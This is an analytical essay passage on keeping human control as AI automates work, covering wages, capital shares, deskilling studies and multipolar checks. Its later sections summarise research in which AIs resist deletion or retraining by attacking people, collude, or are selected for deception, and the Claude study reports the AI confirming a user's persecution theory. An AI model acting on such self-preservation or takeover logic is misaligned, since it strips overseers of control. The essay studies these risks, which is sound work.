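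A society could also reserve some jobs for humans even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them would keep wages growing. They propose this as a way to support pay, but a country that insisted on human judges would also leave some decisions to people.

### Trade does not guarantee a living

Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. This principle, called comparative advantage, is a common reply to the concern that the economy will no longer need human workers, but it doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to avoid starvation.

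Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system can make 100 designs or carry out 10 repairs in an hour, while a mechanic can make 1 design or carry out 2 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it could make 10 designs in the time it takes to do one repair, whereas the mechanic could make only half a design in the time she takes. The AI's owner agrees to give her 8 designs for each repair, which leaves the owner 2 designs better off than if the AI did the repair itself. In a ten-hour day the mechanic carries out 20 repairs and receives 160 designs, 16 times as many as the 10 she could have made alone.

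However, she also has to eat. Before the AI arrived, the plot of land that grew her food rented for 4 designs a day, which she could easily afford. Firms will now pay 300 designs a day to put solar panels and servers on it, and she earns 160. If she refused to trade, she would have only 10 designs and face the same rent. Comparative advantage means that she is better off trading than not trading in a world that already contains the AI, but she may still be worse off than before the AI came.

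Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that innovation can make up for the scarcity of land and energy for a long time, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AI workers pushes wages down. In an economy of humans, starvation limits how far wages can fall, because it reduces the number of workers and so raises pay. When machines can replace people, wages can fall to the cost of running a machine. The author guesses that the chance of wages below subsistence is 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He stresses that this is about wages and not welfare, since people could live well on dividends, state support or charity.

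The mechanic's story is weakest on the price of land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) describes how cheap production can free up money that people and firms then spend competing for things in fixed supply, such as land and good locations. But whether rents rise sharply depends on demand and capacity, and in some cases little changes.

Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives a more hopeful account of history, in which new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines took over the old ones. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old abilities. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what she wants, judges the output and tries again, all of which people could do before the job existed. A machine with the same abilities could take a new job as soon as it appeared. Dario Amodei, the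 chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He expects comparative advantage to keep people relevant in the short term, but not once AI becomes "so broadly effective and so cheap" that the logic stops applying.

### Can ownership replace work?

The mechanic would have no trouble if she owned the plot. She could farm it, or rent it out for 300 designs a day and stop repairing things. Perhaps people could lose their jobs and still support themselves if they owned enough property.

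Suppose that people own 90 per cent of all capital and AI-run firms own the other 10 per cent. All capital earns 20 per cent a year. People spend 5 percentage points of that, so their wealth grows by 15 per cent a year, while the firms reinvest everything. After *t* years people's share of capital is

0.9 × 1.15^*t* / (0.9 × 1.15^*t* + 0.1 × 1.20^*t*)

which comes to about 52 per cent after 50 years and 11 per cent after 100. Nobody takes anything from them. Their wealth grows every year and is more than a thousand times larger after the first 50.

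The example assumes that the firms' 10 per cent belongs to no human being, even indirectly. A firm run by AI normally still belongs to its shareholders, who get richer when it reinvests its profits. For no human to own the 10 per cent, the firms might own one another, or a foundation with an AI trustee might own them all, or the law might let AI systems hold property. If people own everything at the start and the law keeps it that way, their share stays at 100 per cent however fast the firms grow.

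The other assumptions matter to very different degrees. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | People's share after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 52% | 11% |
| All capital earns 10% instead of 20% | 47% | 8% |
| AI-run firms earn 22%, people still earn 20% | 32% | 2% |
| People spend 1 point instead of 5 | 86% | 80% |
| People's spending starts at the same level but rises only 3% a year | 86% | 86% |
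| A yearly levy of 2% on AI-held capital, invested for people | 75% | 57% |
| A yearly levy of 5% on AI-held capital, which people spend | 90% | 90% |
| A public fund holds a third of people's capital and reinvests everything | 79% | 76% |

The result depends on the gap between the rates at which the two sides' capital grows, and hardly at all on the 20 per cent return. The example assumes that people always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, which is less natural than it looks, because after 50 years they would be consuming over a thousand times as much as at the start. If their spending rose by a comfortable 3 per cent a year instead, it would soon be trivial next to their wealth, and their share would settle at about 86 per cent. So people lose the economy if their wants or their costs grow as fast as their wealth, not merely because they have to eat and machines don't. Costs might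 grow that fast if firms kept bidding up the price of land.

Wealth owned by people may also be divided very unequally among them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) applies similar reasoning to this division. The rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, which the economist Thomas Piketty thought would increase inequality for generations. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because a hammer is worth little without someone to use it, so extra capital lost value while labour gained. Full automation would remove this limit on inequality. They expect the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up owning almost everything, so the 86 per cent might belong to a few families.

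A levy of 5 per cent a year on AI-held capital would close the gap by slowing its growth to 15 per cent, the same as people's. People would then keep their 90 per cent share even if they spent all the revenue. A smaller levy would only delay the decline if they spent the revenue. If they invested it, their share would eventually settle at the levy divided by the 5-point gap in growth rates, so a 2 per cent levy would leave them with 40 per cent. The tax would have to cover most of the world, or capital would move to wherever it didn't apply. Trammell and Patel consider a global progressive tax on capital almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality, but Albrecht (2026) disputes this in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*.

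When to tax is a harder problem. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AGI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock, and find that the best rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. Patient people would tax less now so that they could collect more later. This may raise more revenue overall but make it harder for people to keep control. In the unmodified example, the firms' share rises from 10 to 48 per cent in the first 50 years, so a government that waited that long would be trying to tax firms that owned nearly half the economy.

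Public ownership is another way to narrow the same gap. If a third of people's capital sits in a fund that reinvests everything, the fund starts at three times the size of the firms and keeps that ratio, so people's share can never drop below 75 per cent. But such a fund pays nobody anything, and each dividend would make citizens better off now while lowering their share later. Restrepo raises the possibility of treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Sam Altman has proposed taxing capital instead of labour and using the money to give citizens ownership directly. Individual shares would be harder for one government to misuse than a single fund, but their owners could sell them.

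A legal limit is the crudest option. A law could forbid AI-run firms from holding more than 10 per cent of all capital and make them pay any excess to people. It would be only as effective as the authorities' ability to find out who really owns what.

Even secure ownership of 90 per cent of the capital would replace people's wages better than it replaced their power to refuse to work. An unhappy shareholder can vote at the annual meeting or sell, but the machines keep running either way. Her shares, unlike a skill, also have value only if courts and police enforce her ownership, and a state that no longer needs her may have less reason to do so. Ownership does give people time to change the rules while they hold most of the capital and all of the votes. In the example, they keep their majority of the capital for 51 years. To regain it after that, they would have to persuade or force AI-run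 firms to give up property they legally own.

### The employment figures of 2026

No country is near the economy in these models, but by late 2026 there were signs that AI was changing who gets hired. In November, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average,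 while in the economy as a whole it barely changed.

The 1.5 million is the gap between the actual number and the number projected by a trend line, so it depends on how that line is drawn. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Comparing groups of graduates gives better evidence, because interest rates affect all of them. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

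Chatbots do much the same job as call-centre workers, so call centres are a natural place to look for replacement. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, found that worldwide headcount was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, where these jobs had been a way into office work, half of the people who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent reached better-paid roles such as technical support or software.

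The decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread, which is consistent with AI being the cause but doesn't prove it. But The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes Philippine outsourcing, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, as still expanding. In Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, the economist Torsten Slok argues that AI is fuelling the industry's growth. The figures may not conflict, because outsourcing includes much more than answering telephones, and work can shrink worldwide while it moves to the Philippines.

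Neither the American report nor the call-centre data measures political influence. A graduate who cannot find an office job still votes, and the economy still needs tens of millions of people like her. Evidence of lost influence would include strikes that no longer hurt employers, or governments that ignored displaced workers and suffered no consequences. The creation of RAISE US suggests that this has not happened. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), it started with more than $500 million, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who runs it, fears a level of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy", which implies that she thinks people without work can still affect politics.

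## Whether people who depend on AI could still take over from it

The minister imagined earlier could legally switch off the AI that ran her country's hospitals, but the last people who could have done its work had retired decades before. Engineers met a small version of this problem long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) studied what happens to control-room operators when a computer runs an industrial plant. Designers tend to see human operators as unreliable, so they automate everything they can. They leave operators the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the computer and taking over when something goes wrong.

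Taking over is hard because skills fade. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has only watched for a long time may be no better than a novice. She also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that feel, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Yet an emergency takes more skill than usual, because the plant is already malfunctioning.

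Watching an automated plant is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a screen where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, then checking its decisions as it makes them is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

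She also noticed that the damage might take a generation to appear. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, and some people worried that those plants depended on skills that later operators would never acquire.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot at 35,000 feet off Brazil when ice disrupted its airspeed readings, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011). The autopilot disconnected while the captain was out of the cockpit, and a co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. At one point the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft fell at 10,000 feet per minute and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard.

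The pilots had a standard procedure for unreliable airspeed readings, but neither co-pilot called for it. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither had trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude, and less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the jet left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely. The French investigators attributed one co-pilot's excessive control movements to shock "amplified" by the lack of training, according to Flightglobal.

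These pilots had never been taught the skill, which makes them more like the later generation that worried Bainbridge than like her rusty experts. Airliners became much safer over the decades in which autopilots took on more of the work, and one crash doesn't show that automation has made flying more dangerous. Those benefits also make dependence hard to resist, because people gain from automation every ordinary day and need the missing skill only on the rare day when the machine stops.

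### Doctors who work with AI

There are better measurements from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of her performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on her screen.

Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021, and it then switched itself on some days and off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards,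 working without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to prompts become less focused without them. This is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. The date of an examination determined whether it used AI, but every doctor encountered AI at about the same time, and no comparison group went through the same winter without it. Anything else that changed around the new year could therefore explain the decline.

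On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of cases, which was also below the rate before the AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but it would be odd if the doctors' reliance on AI were the only thing that had changed.

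Two results published in 2026 suggest otherwise. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

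The Norwegian study bears more directly on whether people could take over, because its doctors worked without the AI after it was withdrawn, while the Polish doctors kept switching between working with it and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. But their study is also too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the result is compatible with a fall nearly as large as the Polish one.

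*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study of 53 endoscopists. In examinations without AI, the doctors who already found the most adenomas continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classifies the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, which seems right.

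Even if lost skill caused the whole fall in detection in Poland, the hospitals might be right to accept it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If that figure and the 6.0-point Polish fall are both accurate, a clinic whose AI runs 95 per cent of the time gains 0.95 × 8.1 − 0.05 × 6.0, or about 7.4 points on average. (The trials may exaggerate the gain if their unaided doctors had also lost some skill.) A manager who looks only at the average would not pay to maintain doctors' unaided skill.

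### People who ask Claude what to do

People can also give up their judgement while keeping their skills. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated each conversation from none to severe on three scales. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases:

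- **Distorted beliefs**, about 1 conversation in 1,300. For example, Claude confirms a user's theory that the government is persecuting him.
- **Distorted value judgements**, about 1 in 2,100. A user relies on Claude to tell her who is right and wrong in her life.
- **Distorted actions**, about 1 in 6,000. A user hands Claude decision after decision, and sends the messages it writes for him to his girlfriend word for word.

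Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

Users mostly asked for this. They asked what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and they rarely argued with the answer. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words or judgements and regretted it, but it stayed high when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

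None of this shows how much harm Claude did. The researchers saw single conversations and did not follow anyone afterwards. They found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and against their own values in 0.018 per cent. The true rates could be higher, since someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. But the study has no comparison group, and a user who got bad advice from Claude might have got worse from a friend. The model's ratings are also rough. They came within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels.

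Sharma and colleagues don't treat losing a skill as disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer steer by the stars can still go where she wants if she has satellite navigation. That is a sensible way to judge how one person is doing today, but a society that wants to be able to take over from AI also has to ask whether she could find her way if the satellites failed.

### What it would cost to switch off

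A simple formula captures the problem. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of a society's essential work, and that people could at once resume a fraction *r* of what it does. If they switch it off, output falls by

*s*(1 − *r*)

| | People resume 80% (*r* = 0.8) | People resume 50% (*r* = 0.5) | People resume 10% (*r* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does 10% of the work (*s* = 0.1) | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| AI does 50% (*s* = 0.5) | 10% | 25% | 45% |
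| AI does 90% (*s* = 0.9) | 18% | 45% | 81% |

A society that has handed over 90% of its work to AI but could take most of it back is in a better position than one that has handed over half and could take back almost none of it.

Suppose that one company runs the AI and demands an extra tenth of national output for its services. If refusing would cost 81 per cent of output, the government will pay, and the company can ask for much more next year. If refusing would cost only 2 per cent, the government would refuse, so the company wouldn't make the demand. Nobody switches the AI off in either case, but in the second, being able to do so at little loss keeps the price down. The same applies to a well-meaning system that pursues a policy ministers dislike. They can credibly threaten to stop it only if they would rather lose the output than accept the policy. Spare capacity therefore strengthens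 the government's bargaining position every year, even if nobody ever uses it.

The formula leaves out a good deal. Hospitals need power and power stations need spare parts, so a failure in one place can stop work elsewhere, and the real loss may be larger. But people would restore food and water first and let less urgent work wait. How severe the loss is also depends on how rich the society was beforehand. If AI had made a country five times as rich as it is today, an 81 per cent fall would leave it with 95 per cent of today's output, which would be bearable if the food supply and the power grid survived.

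People could also relearn the work. If *s* is 0.9 and *r* rises steadily from 0.1 to 1 over ten years, the total loss is 0.9 × 0.45 × 10, or about four years' output. A society might accept that loss to escape a harm worth 10 per cent of output a year, but it would take about 40 years for the avoided harm to exceed the loss, and few governments plan that far ahead. In an economy where machines have made human labour a tiny part of production, *r* could never get near 1, because there would not be enough people to do the machines' work.

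### Electricity and surgeons

People already depend on others for things they couldn't do themselves. A large city would be in serious trouble after a few days without electricity, and hardly any patient can check a surgeon's work. Few people regard this dependence as a loss of self-government, which raises the question of why depending on AI should be different.

The difference lies in who runs the system, not in how much people depend on it, because for electricity *s* is close to 1 and *r* is close to 0. Bainbridge quotes earlier researchers who noted that even highly automated power networks need people to supervise, maintain and improve them. A government unhappy with a power company can question its managers, dismiss them or nationalise the firm, and the engineers will still come to work and keep the power on. A patient or a court can ask a second surgeon about the first. A surgeon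 who wanted to hold the country to ransom would also have to persuade thousands of colleagues to join in.

AI might pass part of this test. It will answer questions at any hour, perhaps more patiently than a surgeon, and a customer can often change suppliers in an afternoon. If several independent suppliers can each do the work, a government can drop one and keep the service, so *r* should include what the others could take on. This is a good reason not to rely on one system for everything. But having several suppliers helps less if they all use copies of the same model, or if only another AI can tell whether an answer is honest. Whether people can monitor the most capable models is a separate and hard question.

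Nor did safe dependence on electricity come free. Hospitals keep generators and test them.

### Keeping the ability to take over

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly during each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to practise general problem-solving as well as fixed responses. She thought the plant should stop itself where stopping is simple and cheap. She also thought nobody should build a plant if a failure would be too fast for people to handle, no automatic response is reliable enough, and the consequences would be unacceptable. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

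Aviation has moved in this direction. Three of the ten safety recommendations that French investigators issued in July 2011 concerned training in manual flying. In medicine, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors regularly practise with the AI turned off and that hospitals separately track doctors' results with and without AI. Their letter has the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They think doctors can practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors would need if the tool failed or misled them.

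The colonoscopy studies test these ideas only indirectly, and their evidence is mixed. The Polish centres were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, ordinary unaided work did not prevent it. The Norwegian results give some hope that a longer break from AI restores whatever skill people lose. Teaching people about AI's weaknesses may not be enough, since Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed its wrong advice.

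A manual reserve would go further than occasional practice. Suppose that AI does 90 per cent of essential work, and that people take over each part of it for one month a year, producing half as much as the AI would. This would reduce annual output by 0.9 × 1/12 × 1/2, or 3.75 per cent. If it raises *r* from 0.1 to 0.5, switching off the AI would reduce output by 45 per cent instead of 81 per cent. The annual loss looks reasonable for a country, but a firm that kept a reserve would lose business to one that didn't. The law would probably have to require the reserve, much as it requires banks to hold capital against losses.

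Governments could also let AI take on more work only while *s*(1 − *r*), the share of essential work that AI does and people could not resume, stays within a set limit. With a limit of 10 per cent of output, AI could do half of all essential work if people could resume 80 per cent of what it does, a fifth if they could resume half, and only a ninth if they could resume a tenth. Anyone who wants more automation would then have a reason to pay for training people to do the work.

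Measuring *r* is the weak point. A drill with a known end date is easier than a real takeover, and people may do well in it because they learned the work before AI arrived. The Polish endoscopists had all trained without AI, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. Neither study shows how well a doctor can work without AI if she has used it since her first day, so a government would have to repeat its drills as older staff retire.

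Practice also can't preserve an ability that nobody ever had. If a superintelligent system designs a power grid that no engineer understands, training engineers to run it by hand won't work. People could still keep a simpler grid that they know how to operate, and accept that it wastes more electricity.

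## Many superintelligent agents keeping one another in check

People who cannot tell whether an AI system is running their power grid well could ask another system to check. If the second system comes from a rival company or has different goals, it has a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. A multipolar world would extend this to a whole society. Nobody would understand the most capable systems, but the systems would trade with one another, sue one another and deter one another from using force, much as companies and states do now. No system would have to be perfectly trustworthy, as long as the others kept it from getting away with serious misconduct.

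### Services and watchers

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler doubted that superintelligence would have to be a single mind with plans of its own. His slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, explain why. AI systems come out of research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can automate it, and better tools then speed up the making of still better ones. The end point is a set of services that covers everything people can do, including developing new services. Someone who wants a bridge would order a design from one system, a cost estimate from a second and a safety test from a third, and none of them would need goals beyond its task. Drexler said in a talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), that agents would still exist, but as products of the technology rather than its centre.

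Drexler also argued that people could safely use very capable systems to check one another. Systems are unlikely to collude if they differ in design, training and purpose, keep no memory of earlier dealings and cannot exchange private messages. Someone has to set up and maintain these conditions. Customers may not help with this, because handing a whole project to one agent is often easier than assembling it from services.

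*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a 2017 paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, starts from the premise that civilisation, made up of people and machines together, is already a superintelligence, far more capable than any individual. It has no overall goal, but it tends to move in certain directions. Where people deal with one another voluntarily, those directions reflect what they want, because both sides of a voluntary trade expect to gain. The paper favours strengthening this tendency over replacing it with a machine that pursues somebody's definition of human happiness.

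Voluntary exchange needs someone to prevent theft and violence. One proposal, meant to keep that job from going to a single government or AI, is a network of automatic watchers that also watch one another and act early against any watcher that malfunctions. To avoid a surveillance state, the network would report what it had seen to people only when activity met criteria agreed in advance. Its design would be public, and all countries would have to switch it on at the same moment.

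All this depends on secure computers, since watchers can't restrain an AI that can break into their systems. Peterson and colleagues thought most of the necessary techniques had existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but the world had built a multi-trillion-dollar software industry on foundations that nobody could secure. They expected that even a disastrous breach would mostly lead institutions to spend more on familiar methods that don't work. They also accepted that human skills might lose nearly all their economic value, and suggested gradually giving everyone tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. That would give people something to sell, provided the owners of the spacecraft honoured the rights.

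### A game in which both sides attack

A harder case is an AI that wants something its makers don't. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what the law could do if such systems were about as capable as people, give or take a wide margin. AI systems are currently property, so an owner may delete or retrain one at will, and has good reason to if it wastes computing power on its own goals. If the AI expects this, it has a reason to resist, and people who expect it to resist have a reason to act first.

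The paper models this as a game in which people and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. People could attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. In each cell below, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is people's.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
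| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the two rival countries' choice about faster machines. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could each have had 3,000 if neither attacked.

A law against deleting AIs might help, but only for some payoffs, and only if the AIs believed that people would keep paying for their good treatment once it became expensive. Suppose that people could still make the AIs work for them, but the law required people to treat the AIs well enough to raise the AIs' payoff from 0 to 1,500, leaving people with 3,500. The AIs would rather obey and get 1,500 than fight for 1,000, and people would rather have 3,500 than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth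 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could give the AIs more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000.

The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to bring a case.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Each such bargain is small enough for a court to enforce, and in their model it gives each side a payoff of 3. Attacking at the start could win either side 5,000 but would end the game. If they keep bargaining instead, each side has 5,001 after 1,667 bargains.

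Owning property also gives an AI something to lose. A fine would not deter a system that expects to be deleted anyway, but a court can take money from an AI that has a bank account, or bar it from a market. Under this proposal, the rights would come with duties, such as a ban on buying weapons. AIs would not have a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because each of these could suddenly upset the balance.

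### How much trade it takes

The figure of 1,667 bargains is right only if a bargain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more rounds are needed, but it can also make attacking the better choice. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each round that trading ends for some other reason, an endless series of bargains is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000. No number of rounds then adds up to the 5,000 needed for trade to be better. Trade is better only if the chance is below 0.06 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, the series is worth 30,000 and peace looks secure.

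Real rounds could be very short, so a low chance per round may be realistic. But the calculation shows that peace depends on whether an AI's future trade with people is worth more than everything it could take from them now. The paper argues that trade could stay worth more long after AIs surpass people at every task, because of comparative advantage, but that this depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of chips may pay people to look after its servers, since people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy competes with people for it, and would do better to take the power stations and let people "starve in the dark". According to the paper, peace would also fail if an AI were so powerful that it could win while losing almost nothing.

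People could try to ensure that AIs would lose a lot if they attacked. Even an off switch that works only some of the time would help. So would a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, because that would hurt the AIs more than it would hurt people.

Even when trade is worth more than war, both sides have to trust each other, because each still does best to attack if it expects an attack. The less trade is worth, the more trust they need. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, each does better to keep trading unless the chance of an attack is above 83 per cent. If it is worth 5,100, a chance of just over 9 per cent makes attacking first the better choice. Peace therefore becomes fragile as human work loses value, well before trade stops being worthwhile.

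Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes peace more likely among people. In one review, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence may not apply to trade between people and superintelligent AIs, because the AIs might be able to replace human workers with software, which none of the trading partners in these studies could do.

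### Peace among AIs, at whose expense?

The game has only two players, people and AIs. In a world with many AIs, they might keep the peace among themselves and still harm people.

One objection to the decentralised approach is that voluntary bargains may not protect those who are not party to them. People make billions of these bargains a day under reasonably secure property law, and this has not helped orangutans. The buyer and seller of a plantation both gain from the deal, but orangutans have no part in it. Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Global Demand for Natural Resources Eliminated More Than 100,000 Bornean Orangutans* that Borneo lost about 148,500 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, as people cleared forest for timber and plantations and hunted the animals.

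Unlike orangutans, people can sign contracts and appear in court, and they start out owning everything. History gives little support to the popular argument that AIs would respect human property because seizing it would weaken the rule that protects their own. A group can have very reliable property law among its own members and ignore the claims of outsiders. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and, in 1832, a favourable ruling from the Supreme Court. The army drove most of them from their land in 1838 anyway, and the settlers who took it over went on respecting one another's deeds.

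Deterrence leaves a similar gap, because AIs that deter one another can still divide what people own. If three AIs control 30 units of resources each and people control 10, an AI that takes all 10 would have 40, and the other two would have good reason to stop it. But if the three divide the 10 equally, each has 33.3 and none has become a threat to the others. Russia, Prussia and Austria did much the same in 1772, when each took part of Poland, partly to avoid a war among themselves, and two later partitions took the rest of the country.

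People may lose control even if no AI steals from them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" that grows out of management software. The software gives such good advice that companies let it run more and more of the business, and those that hold back fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing come to trade mostly with one another, too fast for human banks or auditors to follow. Consumers get excellent products at very low prices, so regulators can't show that anyone has been harmed. Board members worry, but they can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms keep producing and eventually use up resources that people need but machines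 don't, such as farmland, water and air.

No AI in the story attacks anyone, and Critch thought it was a mistake to look for a culprit. If one firm installed more considerate software, a competitor would take over its business. The boards are the least convincing part of the story, because software that really tried to serve its owners would have warned them early where things were heading. But a board that believed the warning would still lose by acting on it alone, as either of the two rival countries discussed earlier would.

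Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued more generally in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems are subject to natural selection. Natural selection needs only variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how fast the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers make many versions, build on those that succeed and drop the rest. Hendrycks expected competition to favour systems that gather resources, act without waiting for people, and deceive people when that helps them. Evolution has also produced a good deal of cooperation, mostly among relatives and those who can return a favour. He feared that AIs would therefore cooperate with one another and not with people, who would be neither related to them nor able to return their favours.

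But selection favours whatever traits the selector rewards. Wolves became dogs because people chose which animals to feed and breed. Similarly, as long as people buy and train AI systems, obedience is a selling point. Hendrycks's argument is strongest for traits that customers cannot see, such as a tendency to cheat without leaving evidence. It also gets stronger as AIs take over the buying and training.

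### Copying whatever works

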